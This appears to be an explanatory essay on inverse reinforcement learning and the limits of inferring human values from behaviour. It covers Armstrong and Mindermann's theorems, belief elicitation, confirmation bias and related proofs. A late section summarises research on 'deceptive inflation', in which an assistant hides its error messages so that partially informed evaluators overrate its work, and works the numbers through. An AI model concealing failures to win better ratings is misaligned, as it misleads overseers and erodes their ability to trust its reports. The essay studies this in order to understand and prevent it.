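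Even knowing what type of planner a person has may not be enough to determine their values. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied a class of agents that includes hyperbolic discounters, who plan to wait for a larger payment and then take a smaller one early. They proved that inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot infer enough about such an agent's reward function to identify the best policy for it.

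### Any values fit any behaviour

Suppose the doughnut buyer faces only two situations, so their whole policy consists of two choices. They buy doughnuts when they walk past the shop, and they choose fruit when they order on Monday for delivery on Friday.

Now pick any reward function, for instance one under which doughnuts are worth 1 and fruit −1 in both situations. Define a planner that ignores whatever reward function it receives and always returns "doughnuts at the shop, fruit when ordering ahead". This planner turns the chosen reward function into exactly the observed policy, so the two are compatible. It would do the same with any other reward function, and a similar planner exists for any other policy. Therefore:

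for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π

Behaviour rules out some planners. A planner that picks the same food everywhere, whatever the rewards, cannot produce the doughnut buyer's policy. Behaviour also rules out some combinations of planner and reward function, but never a reward function alone.

This explains how Evans and colleagues could infer preferences successfully despite the theorem. They considered only six planners, which varied in whether the agent was prone to temptation, foresaw it, and knew which restaurants were open. Armstrong and Mindermann write that the inference unsurprisingly works with such a short list. Even so, one conclusion was that either the agent's choices were very noisy or the agent did not foresee its own temptation, without establishing which. Armstrong and Mindermann add that they don't mean this as a criticism,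 because nobody can infer anything without some such list.

### Five explanations of two choices

Planners that respond to rewards can produce the same behaviour from very different values. The ambiguity therefore remains even if we exclude, as implausible, people whose values have no influence on what they do.

In the explanation most people would find sensible, fruit has a reward of 1 and doughnuts have a reward of 0 in both situations. The planner picks the option with the higher reward, except at the shop, where it takes whatever is within reach.

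The negative of a planner, −p, treats R as p would treat −R. Negating both the planner and the reward function therefore changes nothing about the behaviour:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

In the doughnut case, negating the sensible pair gives a person who prefers doughnuts. They systematically choose the worse option when they order ahead, and at the shop they take what is within reach, which happens to be what they want.

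The other three pairs are degenerate, meaning that they reproduce the policy without explaining it. The first combines an indifferent planner, which follows the policy as a fixed list, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. The second combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The third is the negation of the second, so its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward function gives −1 for whatever the person does.

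Suppose a delivery service takes over both choices and acts on one of these reward functions:

| Pair | Rewards at the shop (doughnuts, fruit) | Rewards when ordering ahead (doughnuts, fruit) | Planner | What the service brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Takes the higher reward, but gives in at the shop | Fruit both times |
| Sensible, negated | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | Takes the lower reward, but gives in at the shop | Doughnuts both times |
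| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Follows a fixed list | Anything |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Takes the higher reward | Doughnuts, then fruit |
| Greedy, negated | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Takes the lower reward | Fruit, then doughnuts |

All five pairs predict the same two choices, yet between them they recommend every possible combination of deliveries.

The table also illustrates a claim that *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, a short post on the paper, makes: biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, write this as

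H(R, p) > H(π)

where H is entropy, a measure in bits of how uncertain the learner is. Since the planner and the reward function determine the policy, the left side equals H(π) plus whatever uncertainty about the pair remains once the policy is known. If the five pairs in the table were the only candidates and equally probable, log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, would remain, and no further observation of the person could supply them. The inequality is strict as long as the learner takes at least two pairs with the same policy seriously.

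Armstrong and Mindermann call a premise that separates such pairs a normative assumption. Formally, it can be a change to the pairs' prior probabilities. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is, with the person's behaviour as the "is" and their reward function as the "ought".

### How much a learner can lose

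Armstrong and Mindermann's other theorem concerns regret. Let v be the total reward that some policy earns under a reward function R, and let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could earn. The policy's regret under R is M − v. Under −R every total changes sign, so the best policy earns −m, this one earns −v, and the regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to a fixed amount:

(M − v) + (v − m) = M − m

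At least one of the policy's regrets under R and −R must be half of M − m or more. M − m is the regret of the worst possible policy under R. Choosing the R with the largest gap therefore gives the theorem that the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have. The person's behaviour cannot improve this bound because it is compatible with both R and −R.

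In the doughnut example, the gap is largest when one food is worth 1 and the other −1 in each situation. The best total is then 2 and the worst is −2, so the gap is 4 and every delivery policy risks losing at least 2 points. A service that flipped a coin for each delivery would lose at most 2 on average, whatever the person valued. Knowing everything the person would ever do therefore doesn't let the service guarantee a better result than a coin flip. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example with two states, where the reward may lie in either one. In the worst case, an agent can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

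The bound covers every reward function, however strange, so it does not predict how badly a real delivery service would do. In one of the three reviews of Armstrong and Mindermann that NeurIPS published in 2018, the reviewer made a similar objection, writing that existing methods may not recover the true reward but still perform well enough and come with some guarantees. That is a fair point about tasks where people are close to rational. It is consistent with the theorem because those guarantees depend on an assumption about the planner.

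*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) had already proved the bound for agents that see a corrupted version of their reward. Its example is a house robot that gets maximum reward from standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. If the robot bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one and the shower reward correct. The proof replaces every true reward r with 1 − r, and the corruption with one that undoes the change, so the robot sees the same rewards as before. The corruption has the same role as the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. Another NeurIPS reviewer pointed this out and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to put less emphasis on the regret bound and more on their argument about simplicity.

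### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

No-free-lunch theorems in learning theory show that a learner cannot generalise from its data if every hypothesis is equally likely. A standard remedy is to give simpler hypotheses a higher starting probability, which often makes generalisation possible. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this simplicity prior, a formal version of Occam's razor, fails to pick out the sensible pair of planner and reward function.

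They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. A simplicity prior might halve the probability of a planner and reward function pair for every extra bit of program length. No pair compatible with the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself, because adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy.

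The degenerate pairs are close to this floor because each one consists of the policy and a few basic operations. For the indifferent pair, the operations are "return the policy, whatever the reward" and "return zero". For the greedy pair, they are "take the action with the highest reward" and "return 1 if the policy would take this action, otherwise 0". The negative of the greedy pair uses the same operations with minus signs added.

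The argument requires a "reasonable" programming language, which here means one where such operations are short to write. Let c be the most that any of them adds to a program, in bits, and let K be the complexity. Then

K(any compatible pair) ≥ K(π) − c

K(each degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + 4c

and each degenerate pair lies within 5c bits of the simplest compatible pair. If the policy takes a million bits to write down and c is 20, that is a difference of at most 100 bits in a million.

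Negating a planner and a reward function is also a basic operation, so every pair, including the sensible one, is within c bits of its negative in complexity. A simplicity prior therefore provides little basis for choosing between a person's values and their exact opposite.

All of this follows from the definition of a reasonable language. To complete the argument, Armstrong and Mindermann must also show that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They approach this by calculating a shortfall for each state, which is the reward of the action the person takes minus the highest available reward. The shortfall is 0 everywhere for the greedy and indifferent pairs, and −1 everywhere for the negated greedy pair. For the sensible explanation of the doughnut buyer, it is −1 at the shop and 0 when ordering ahead.

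With two situations, that is hardly more complicated. But a real person's shortfalls would form a long, irregular record. It would also include every time they gave up an immediate reward for a later one, so it would not be simple even if the planner were perfectly rational. A program for the sensible pair must contain enough information to produce both the policy and this record. If the record takes more than 5c bits on top of the policy, the sensible pair must be more complex than all three degenerate pairs.

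This last inference is valid, but Armstrong and Mindermann defend its premise only with informal arguments. The published version of their paper states as a conjecture that the sensible pair is complex.

Other ways of measuring simplicity have similar problems. Penalising long running times does not rule out the indifferent pair, which takes about as long to run as the policy. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the indifferent pair, whose reward function is zero, while limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy pair. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that even if the planner and reward function had to be about equally complex, a learner could divide the states into two groups and use a different degenerate pair in each. With the doughnut buyer, it could follow the fixed list at the shop and use the greedy pair for orders placed in advance.

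### Objections to the simplicity argument

The most technical objection concerns the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is exceptionally short. But the designer would need to know which pair was sensible, so the language would contain the normative assumption.

The size of c is a harder problem. The reviewer who had noticed the earlier proof complained that nothing in the paper limits c, and that 5c seemed contrived to make the proof work. A larger c makes the premise about shortfalls stronger and the result about degenerate pairs weaker. The reviewer later found the authors' explanation of the premise convincing and raised the paper's score.

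Even a small c can matter, depending on the prior. If each extra bit halves a pair's probability, a difference of 20 bits means odds of about a million to one. So the proof that a pair and its negative are within c bits of each other does not show that a simplicity prior would give them similar probabilities. The difference depends on the language used to describe them. It could be almost zero in a language with equally short commands for "take the highest" and "take the lowest", but another language might make one of the pairs much more probable, and not necessarily the right one.

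The premise about shortfalls could also be false, because the shortest program for a person's policy might represent what the person wants and then simulate how they try to get it. The sensible pair would then be about as simple as the policy, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly more complex because they have to include the policy. This is possible even if the sensible pair is enormously complex, since its complexity matters only relative to that of the shortest program for the same behaviour. The information argument doesn't rule this out either, because knowing the policy may leave several pairs open even if the shortest program for that policy uses the sensible one.

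The shortest program seems unlikely to be so neatly divided. A program that simulated a brain would have many parts, and someone would still have to decide which to count as values and which as mechanisms that serve or obstruct those values. But this is a guess about human minds, and neither side has proved its case. Another reviewer complained that the paper makes strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on people. The theorems don't need experiments, but the conjecture is partly about people, so evidence about how minds work could support or weaken it.

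Scientists face the same kind of ambiguity, but for them it can be harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* considers a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation will ever change the relative probability of the two theories, but physicists can ignore the angels because both theories give the same predictions. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also predict the same behaviour, but a system may do very different things depending on which account it acts on, as with the doughnut deliveries.

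### Why people still agree about mistakes

The strongest reason to doubt the result is that people infer one another's values all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a spelling bee contestant who gets a letter wrong, curses, calls themselves an idiot, then blushes and looks at their feet. Nobody watching would think the contestant wanted to misspell the word.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about which behaviour is irrational. They describe the human ability to read other minds as "noisy and imperfect, but certainly not random". They attribute this agreement to shared assumptions, such as that embarrassment is a sign of having failed at something one wanted to do. A learner without that assumption would observe only a red face and some words, which under the greedy pair would be things the contestant wanted to do. The contestant's own account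 of their wishes wouldn't help, because giving it is also part of their policy.

This reply seems right about the theorem. When two observers share an assumption, their agreement doesn't show that either could have done without it. But the agreement does suggest that a fairly small set of assumptions could cover many cases, which would help anyone building a preference learner. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves say that simplicity becomes useful once some normative assumptions have been made. For example, it is simpler to suppose that most displays of shame mean much the same thing than to interpret each one separately. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) proposes a different kind of assumption, that human values have a rational structure which lets a learner infer some of them from others.

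Looking inside the person might also help, since the theorem is only about behaviour. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls with a strong hand against Bob. She may want to win his money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and be relying on his confident play, which suggests that his hand is even better. The call makes sense under either reward function, even though the two are exact opposites.

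If Alice were a computer program, reading the code might show whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called when she expected to win or to lose. But the reader would have to trust that a variable labelled as the probability of winning represented that probability, and we don't have even such labels for a human brain.

### What this means for testers

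The theorem applies to tests of preference learners. Suppose a learner turns each record of choices into a single reward function, R̂. For any record, a tester can program a simulated person who has the reward function −R̂ and an indifferent planner that produces the same choices. The learner will again infer R̂, the reverse of this person's true reward function, so it fails unless R̂ treats every option alike. Adding scenarios to the test does not help, because the tester can extend the simulated person's list of choices to cover them.

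Therefore, no set of choice scenarios can prove that a learner works for every possible planner. The regret bound applies even to a learner that reports uncertainty instead of a single answer.

Scenarios can separate explanations that the tester has named in advance, as the keyboard test does. Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, shows how quickly the list of explanations can grow. In the paper's example, a person bids for milk or dark chocolate in an auction designed to reward honest bids. The announcer mentions a random number beforehand and describes the milk chocolate as "sweet" and the dark as "sour".

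The person's bids rise and fall with the number they have just heard, which could be an anchoring bias or a real pleasure in naming prices close to that number. The person also bids more for milk chocolate. They may prefer it, they may prefer dark chocolate but be biased by the pleasant associations of "sweet", or the description may change how much they enjoy the chocolate. Combining the two explanations of the number's effect with the three explanations of the higher bids for milk chocolate gives six pairs of planner and reward function, all of which produce the same bids.

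A tester could let the bidder choose the number, or describe the dark chocolate as "savoury". Armstrong argues that such experiments rely on assumptions the tester may not notice, though he doesn't deny that they seem informative. For instance, the tester assumes that people want more money, are reasonably good at getting it, and either know about anchoring or think the number is irrelevant. If the bidder chooses a number that cancels the anchoring effect, a rival explanation can still fit this behaviour by including a reward for choosing such numbers. People find that reward absurd because of what they already assume about human beings, but the learner has no such assumptions unless its designer supplies them.

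A test report should therefore list the planners it covered along with the score. Others can check a claim like "The learner recovered the true reward function for people with any of these six planners." If someone later finds evidence for a seventh planner, they can add it to the test, and a learner that passed before might then fail.

The negated pairs can also reveal a learner's assumptions. A tester can give the learner the doughnut buyer's two choices and check which reward function it infers. If it infers that the buyer prefers fruit, it is wrong about the simulated buyer who prefers doughnuts and always orders the wrong thing in advance. Few designers would want to fix that error, since almost nobody chooses that way. But the data did not determine the learner's choice between the two buyers, so the tester should be able to find the assumption behind it in the human model or the prior.

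## Proofs that false beliefs can pass for values, and what intervention adds

People act on what they believe as well as on what they want. Suppose the doughnut buyer would rather have fruit but thinks the shop's fruit is usually unripe. They buy doughnuts most evenings because doughnuts look like the better option, not because they are giving in to temptation. Beliefs are part of the planner, so the theorem that any values fit any behaviour already covers this case. But a tester can sometimes measure or change beliefs.

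### Bets reveal belief and value together

Suppose a doughnut is worth 2 points and unripe fruit is worth nothing. A doubtful buyer values ripe fruit at 5 points but thinks there is only a 30% chance that the shop's fruit is ripe. A confident buyer values ripe fruit at 1.5 points and is certain that the shop's fruit is ripe. Both buyers therefore expect 1.5 points from the shop's fruit (0.3 × 5 and 1 × 1.5), so with beta at 1 they both choose doughnuts 62% of the time. A delivery service whose fruit is always ripe should bring fruit to the doubtful buyer and doughnuts to the confident one, but it can't use their shop purchases to tell which buyer is which.

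The same is true of any bet, because its worth to a person depends on a probability multiplied by a value. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a remedy in *Truth and Probability* (1926). He started from what he called an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth matters to the person only because of what they win or lose by it. For most people, "the coin will land heads" is an example.

The tester offers ripe fruit if the coin lands heads and doughnuts if it lands tails, or the same bet with the prizes swapped. Let p be the person's belief in heads, and let F and D be the values of fruit and doughnuts. If the person is indifferent between the two bets, then

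p · F + (1 − p) · D = p · D + (1 − p) · F

which rearranges to (2p − 1)(F − D) = 0. A person who isn't indifferent between fruit and doughnuts must therefore have p = 0.5, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* derive. The tester now knows one belief without having had to know F or D.

The tester can then use that belief to measure values. *The Next Swan*, an essay on Ramsey, describes how he builds a scale by offering choices between a certain outcome and a bet. For instance, an outcome that the person finds as good as an even chance of fruit or nothing must lie halfway between fruit and nothing. Once the scale is fine enough, the tester can use it to measure other beliefs. The tester might offer a bet that gives the buyer a box of ripe fruit from elsewhere if the shop's fruit is ripe today, and nothing if it isn't. The doubtful buyer will value this bet at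 30% of the way from nothing to the box, and the confident buyer will value it as highly as the box itself.

The method assumes that people weigh values by probabilities without bias. It also assumes that a prize's value doesn't depend on the event being bet on. That may be false here, since a box of fruit is less useful on a day when the shop also has ripe fruit. Economists call this dependence state-dependent utility.

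Suppose someone will pay at most 40 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains. They stand to gain 60 cents in the rain and lose 40 cents otherwise. Let p be their belief that it will rain, a the value to them of extra money when it rains, and b its value when it is dry. At the highest price they will pay,

0.6 · p · a = 0.4 · (1 − p) · b

If money is worth the same in any weather, p is 0.4. If it is worth twice as much in the rain, perhaps because they need a taxi then, p is 0.25. More small bets on rain would only measure the same combination of belief and value.

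The economist Charles Manski has argued for asking people how likely they think events are and using the answers alongside their choices. This replaces an assumption about beliefs with the assumption that people report their beliefs accurately. A tester can partly check the reports by seeing whether they predict how people bet.

### Choices with later consequences

People make many choices based on what they believe will follow. Economists study these choices with dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person weighs each action's immediate reward against the rewards they expect later. To explain someone's behaviour, such a model needs a reward function, a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count, and the person's beliefs about each action's consequences.

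Rawat and Rust show that behaviour provides too little information to determine both a person's rewards and their beliefs. With ten situations and two possible actions in each, a complete record of behaviour gives ten choice probabilities. The unknowns are 20 rewards and 180 separate probabilities for what the person thinks each action will lead to.

One reward function always fits. Set the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it:

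r̂(s, a) = log π(a | s)

Here s is the situation, a is the action and π is the person's policy. When beta is 1, the Boltzmann formula takes the exponential of each reward, which gives back the original probabilities. These already sum to 1, so the fit is exact. Under this reward function, the future is worth the same whatever the person does, so each choice looks as if they made it for its own sake.

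At a corner, the doughnut buyer can turn left to a fruit stall or right to the doughnut shop. Reaching the stall is worth 2 points to the buyer, reaching the shop is worth 0, and the buyer doesn't care which street they walk down. With beta at 1 and no discounting, they turn left 88% of the time. The log-probability reward function gives −0.13 for turning left, −2.13 for turning right and 0 for reaching either destination. Left is again ahead by 2 points, so this function also predicts 88%. But if the stall and the shop swap places and the buyer knows it, the buyer will turn right 88% of the time, while the log-probability rewards still predict a left turn 88% of the time.

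There are infinitely many such reward functions. Any assignment of numbers to situations, e.g., 2 for the stall, produces one. The reward for each action rises by the discounted number for the situation it is expected to lead to, and falls by the number for the situation the person is leaving. These changes cancel over time, so the person's choices stay the same, but only as long as actions have the consequences assumed when the changes were calculated. Rawat and Rust point out that reward functions that agree perfectly in one environment can therefore predict different behaviour in another.

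Economists often deal with this by assuming they know the reward of one action in every situation. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read serialised fiction that set the reward for giving up on a story to zero. If the assumption is wrong, the model still fits the data perfectly. For example, a researcher who assumes the stall and the shop are both worth nothing will conclude that the doughnut buyer likes the left-hand street.

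More varied data can help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that a learner can identify rewards up to a constant if it observes the person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. In the example, the learner would see whether the buyer follows the stall or keeps to the street. They also cite a result that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both their rewards and their discount factors.

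Researchers in this area commonly assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. Suppose nobody tells the buyer that the stall has moved. They still turn left and reach the doughnut shop, so a learner that assumes rational expectations concludes that they like the left-hand street. The extra environment was supposed to identify the rewards, but it has given the learner more evidence for a wrong answer.

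Researchers can also infer beliefs from known rewards. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis that set the servers' reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With the rewards fixed and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer from the direction of the serves how the players thought each direction affected their chances. A tester who assigns participants a goal could do the same, but would have to assume that the participants' mistakes come from their beliefs and not from some other bias.

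### When people misperceive outcomes

Experience doesn't always correct a false belief, because people can misread the experience. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a multi-armed bandit, a standard model in which a user repeatedly chooses among several options, each with a fixed probability of success that the user doesn't know. For example, someone might choose a café for lunch every day, where each lunch is either good or bad.

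The user updates their beliefs about each café by Bayes' rule. They choose where to eat by Thompson sampling, which means they draw a success rate for each café at random from their current beliefs and go to the one with the highest draw. This makes them keep trying cafés they are unsure about. An observer sees where they eat but not how good the lunches are.

Suppose that the user misjudges lunches at a fixed rate. They perceive a good lunch as good with probability u and a bad lunch as good with probability v. If a fraction μ of a café's lunches are good, the fraction they perceive as good is

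ν = u · μ + v · (1 − μ)

With u at 0.8 and v at 0.2, a café with a true rate of 0.9 appears to have a rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and one with a true rate of 0.4 appears to have a rate of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44.

Suppose an unbiased user lives in another town, where the cafés really do have rates of 0.74 and 0.44. If the two users start with the same beliefs, they are equally likely to choose a given café on the first day. Whichever one they choose, they are also equally likely to think that lunch was good. Any given change in their beliefs is therefore equally likely for both, and so is any given choice on the second day. The same argument applies to every later day, so any sequence of choices is exactly as probable for the biased user as for the unbiased one.

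An observer who has to guess which user they are watching will therefore be wrong at least half the time for one of the users, however long they watch. If a good lunch means one that suits the person's tastes, the theorem also implies that the observer can't tell distorted perception from different tastes.

How much this harms a preference learner depends on the distortion. The gap between the two cafés' rates is multiplied by u − v, so here it shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3 and the better café still looks better. But if u is 0.3 and v is 0.8, the café with a true rate of 0.9 appears to have a rate of 0.35, and the one with a true rate of 0.4 appears to have 0.60. The user will come to favour the worse café, and a learner that trusts their choices will recommend it.

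In simulations, Biechy and colleagues trained classifiers to identify biased users based on up to 800 choices, and the classifiers were right about 50% of the time. Since the simulated users met the theorem's assumptions, this result mainly confirms that the code was correct. An observer who also saw the true outcomes could distinguish the two kinds of user.

### The confirmation trap

Confirmation bias is harder on the user because the distortion grows with their confidence. In the version that Biechy and colleagues study, the user perceives every good lunch correctly, but the more they expect from a café, the less likely they are to notice a bad one. If m is the success rate they expect, the probability of noticing a bad lunch is at most

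C · (1 − m)ᵏ

where C is positive and k is greater than 1.

In one simulation, C was 1, k was 2, and the user started as if they had had two good lunches and one bad one at a café. They therefore expected 2/3 of its lunches to be good and noticed one in nine of the bad ones. After seven more lunches that they perceived as good, they expected 9/10 to be good and noticed one in a hundred of the bad ones.

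The chance of noticing a bad lunch shrinks so quickly that its sum over all future lunches is finite. Biechy and colleagues use this to prove that, as long as the user isn't too hopeful about the other cafés, there is a probability greater than zero that the user never notices a bad lunch and eats at an inferior café forever. An unbiased user's total regret grows only with the logarithm of time, but a trapped user loses the same amount every day on average.

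The simulation had four options with true success rates of 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. After 1,000 rounds, the biased users had 17 times as much regret as the unbiased ones, and 1,824 of 4,000 were stuck on the option with a rate of 0.5. Their starting beliefs contributed a lot to this, because they expected a rate of 0.67 from that option and 0.25 from each of the others. A Boltzmann learner would infer that one of these stuck users strongly preferred the option, because the user chose it almost every time.

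### Exposing the bias with forced failures

The observer can expose a trapped user by intervening. Biechy and colleagues propose making the user's favourite option fail many times in a row and watching what the user chooses next. An unbiased user will lose faith in the option and switch to another, while a user with strong confirmation bias will perceive most of the failures as successes and keep choosing it.

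Suppose two users start with beliefs equivalent to having had five good lunches and one bad one at their favourite café. After 16 forced failures, the unbiased user expects a success rate of 5/22, or 23%. A biased user who has perceived all 16 as good expects 21/22, or 95%. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the biased user starts out confident enough, some finite number of forced failures lets the observer identify the user's type from the next choice with as little error as the observer wants. For the case they simulated, the proof guarantees that 260 failures are enough for an error of at most 10%, but about 16 were enough in the simulation to identify 95% of users correctly.

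However, the simulated bias was extreme. With C at 0.01, this user notices fewer than three bad lunches in 10,000 from the start. Biechy and colleagues also tried weaker biases. The test needed 18 failures when the user initially noticed about 8% of them, and about 24 when the user initially noticed 11%.

A gentler version lets the user choose freely but makes the option fail whenever they choose it. For the extreme bias, this took 27 rounds, and an unbiased user experienced about 10 forced failures instead of 16. For the user who initially noticed 11% of failures, it did not reach the same accuracy within 600 rounds.

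Forcing failures does not help detect a fixed distortion if v is 0, meaning that the user recognises every bad lunch but sometimes mistakes a good one for a bad one. With u at 0.8, a café with a true rate of 0.9 looks to this user like one with a rate of 0.72. The biased user and an unbiased user at a café with a true rate of 0.72 both record every forced failure as a failure, so they keep behaving alike. Forced successes would separate them, because the biased user would record one in five as a failure.

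If v is above 0, the biased user perceives some forced failures as successes and the unbiased user doesn't, so the two are no longer equivalent. Biechy and colleagues list how well any intervention would separate them as an open question. They also don't know whether an observer who never intervenes could identify confirmation bias. The proof that watching is not enough covers only the fixed distortion. They suggest also watching many users who share an environment, because the group's choices may reveal what the environment is like and leave only a few ambiguous users to test.

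The forced-failure test also relies on a model of the user, which assumes that they care only about good lunches and would leave a café that stopped serving them. Someone who returns after 16 bad lunches may be biased or may like the waiter. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that habits, changing goals and strategic behaviour could also explain people's choices, and that their guarantees hold only for the class of users they assume.

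They also ran a small test with Qwen3-4B, a language model that can run on a single graphics card. Given only a user's choices, it identified biased users with 49% to 51% accuracy. When the log also included forced failures, accuracy rose to 68%. Its confidence scores were more informative than its verdicts. At best, it gave a biased user a higher score than an unbiased one 92% of the time.

In another experiment, Qwen3-4B played the user. Biechy and colleagues gave it an account of an option's past record, showed it a failure and asked what had happened. It generally misreported the failure as a success more often when the record was better. The error rate peaked at 35% when the expected success rate was 0.83, although the experiment tested rates up to 0.95. The confirmation trap requires users to miss nearly all failures as they approach certainty, and the experiment found nothing close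 to that.

Forced failures also burden the people being tested. Biechy and colleagues write that even 16 in a row would be far too disruptive in real interactions, where users would become frustrated, lose trust or leave. An unbiased user would go through them for no benefit, and a false positive could lead a system to override a correct belief. Even a correct diagnosis wouldn't by itself make the user better off. Biechy and colleagues argue that systems should never fabricate outcomes, and should test users only with consent, when little is at stake and with real evidence that the user can check.

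### Why uncertain choices can help

So far, uncertainty has made it harder to infer what people value. Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), prove that under some assumptions it makes it easier. Their main example is an emergency doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the cost of treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the cost of failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected cost of (1 − q) · c and not treating has an expected cost of q · (1 − c). The doctor should treat when

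q · (1 − c) ≥ (1 − q) · c

which simplifies to q ≥ c. The probability at which the doctor starts treating patients is therefore equal to c, and it reveals how they weigh one mistake against the other.

If every patient either clearly was or clearly wasn't having a heart attack, all doctors would make the same decisions whatever their c, and nobody could learn anything about it. The useful patients are those near the threshold. Laidlaw and Russell prove that a learner can estimate c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

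ln(2/δ) / (d · ε)

decisions, where d measures how common patients near the threshold are. If all probabilities of a heart attack are equally common, then d is 1, and about 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes about 740.

The result extends to some doctors who make systematic mistakes. A doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate may treat the wrong patients, but the same number of decisions is enough if the doctor makes the best use of those two measurements and the learner is told which two they are. If the learner isn't told, it needs more decisions, and a further technical condition must hold. But Laidlaw and Russell show that assuming only that the doctor is close to optimal isn't enough to identify c, even with unlimited data.

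All of this assumes that the chooser minimises expected loss, at least among the decision rules they consider, and that the chooser and the learner both know the true probabilities. A false belief violates this assumption. Suppose a doctor's c is 0.4, meaning they consider a missed heart attack 1.5 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If the doctor believes every probability in this range is twice its true value, they start treating patients at a true probability of 0.2. The learner then infers that c is 0.2 and that the doctor considers a missed heart attack four times as bad.

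Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that the true probabilities are rarely known in practice and that people may not minimise expected loss. The result gives testers a good reason to include close calls, but they should also find out how likely participants think each outcome is.

### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Beliefs matter in the same way when people rate an AI system's work. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback when evaluators see only part of what the system did. They assume that an evaluator forms a belief about what happened from what they see, then chooses between two pieces of work by the Boltzmann formula, based on the value they expect each to have. A learner that assumes evaluators see everything will infer how good the work looks to them instead of how good it is.

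One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. Say the installation succeeds half the time, and a success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0. Installing is then worth 0.5 on average with errors visible and 0 with errors hidden.

The evaluator sees a success message, an error message or nothing. If they see nothing, they think it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure or didn't try, so they value the silence at −3. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−3) = 1.5, three times as much as installing openly. The learner infers that the evaluator prefers hidden errors, when the evaluator just doesn't know what happened. A more suspicious evaluator, who was more than 5/6 sure that silence meant a hidden failure, would value silence below −5 and not make this mistake.

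Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the assistant scores better by making evaluators overestimate its work. The opposite failure, overjustification, occurs when the assistant wastes effort making good work visible. They compare it to a PhD student who spends an hour with their supervisor going over last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. An evaluator who is too suspicious of silence can cause it, for example by favouring an assistant that fills the log with unwanted detail. Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, any policy that is best by the inferred values but not by the true ones must show at least one of these failures.

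A learner that knows exactly what evaluators believe may do better, but some ambiguity can remain. For example, a success message looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. If the evaluator thinks both cases are equally likely, their feedback reveals only the average value of the two kinds of success. An average of 6 could mean that both are worth 6, or that an open success is worth 0 and a success with hidden errors is worth 12. A learner that settled on the second interpretation would teach the assistant to hide errors, despite having modelled the evaluator's beliefs correctly. In other cases no ambiguity remains, and Lang and colleagues prove that small enough errors in the assumed beliefs then cause only small errors in the inferred values.

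In 2024, they tried this on four small simulated cases with a synthetic evaluator. Ordinary training didn't find the best policy in any of them. Training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three, but they attributed one of those successes to luck because the theory left the answer ambiguous.

This approach would be hard to apply to real evaluators, since it requires a probability for everything that might have happened given everything they might see. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) tries to make it more practical by modelling only the features that evaluators believe the work to have, such as whether the installation succeeded. It proves that the ambiguity disappears if this model of their beliefs is complete, and it proposes using large pretrained models to build it. The proposal depends on the pretrained models representing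 these features as people do. There is some evidence that they do, but no guarantee.

A tester can also vary what evaluators see. Some rate the assistant from the usual log, and others from a complete record that includes the hidden errors. The tester then compares the values the learner infers from each group. If the groups want the same things and judge in the same way, any difference between the inferred values must come from what the evaluators believed had happened.

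## Proofs about how far a wrong human model misleads the learner

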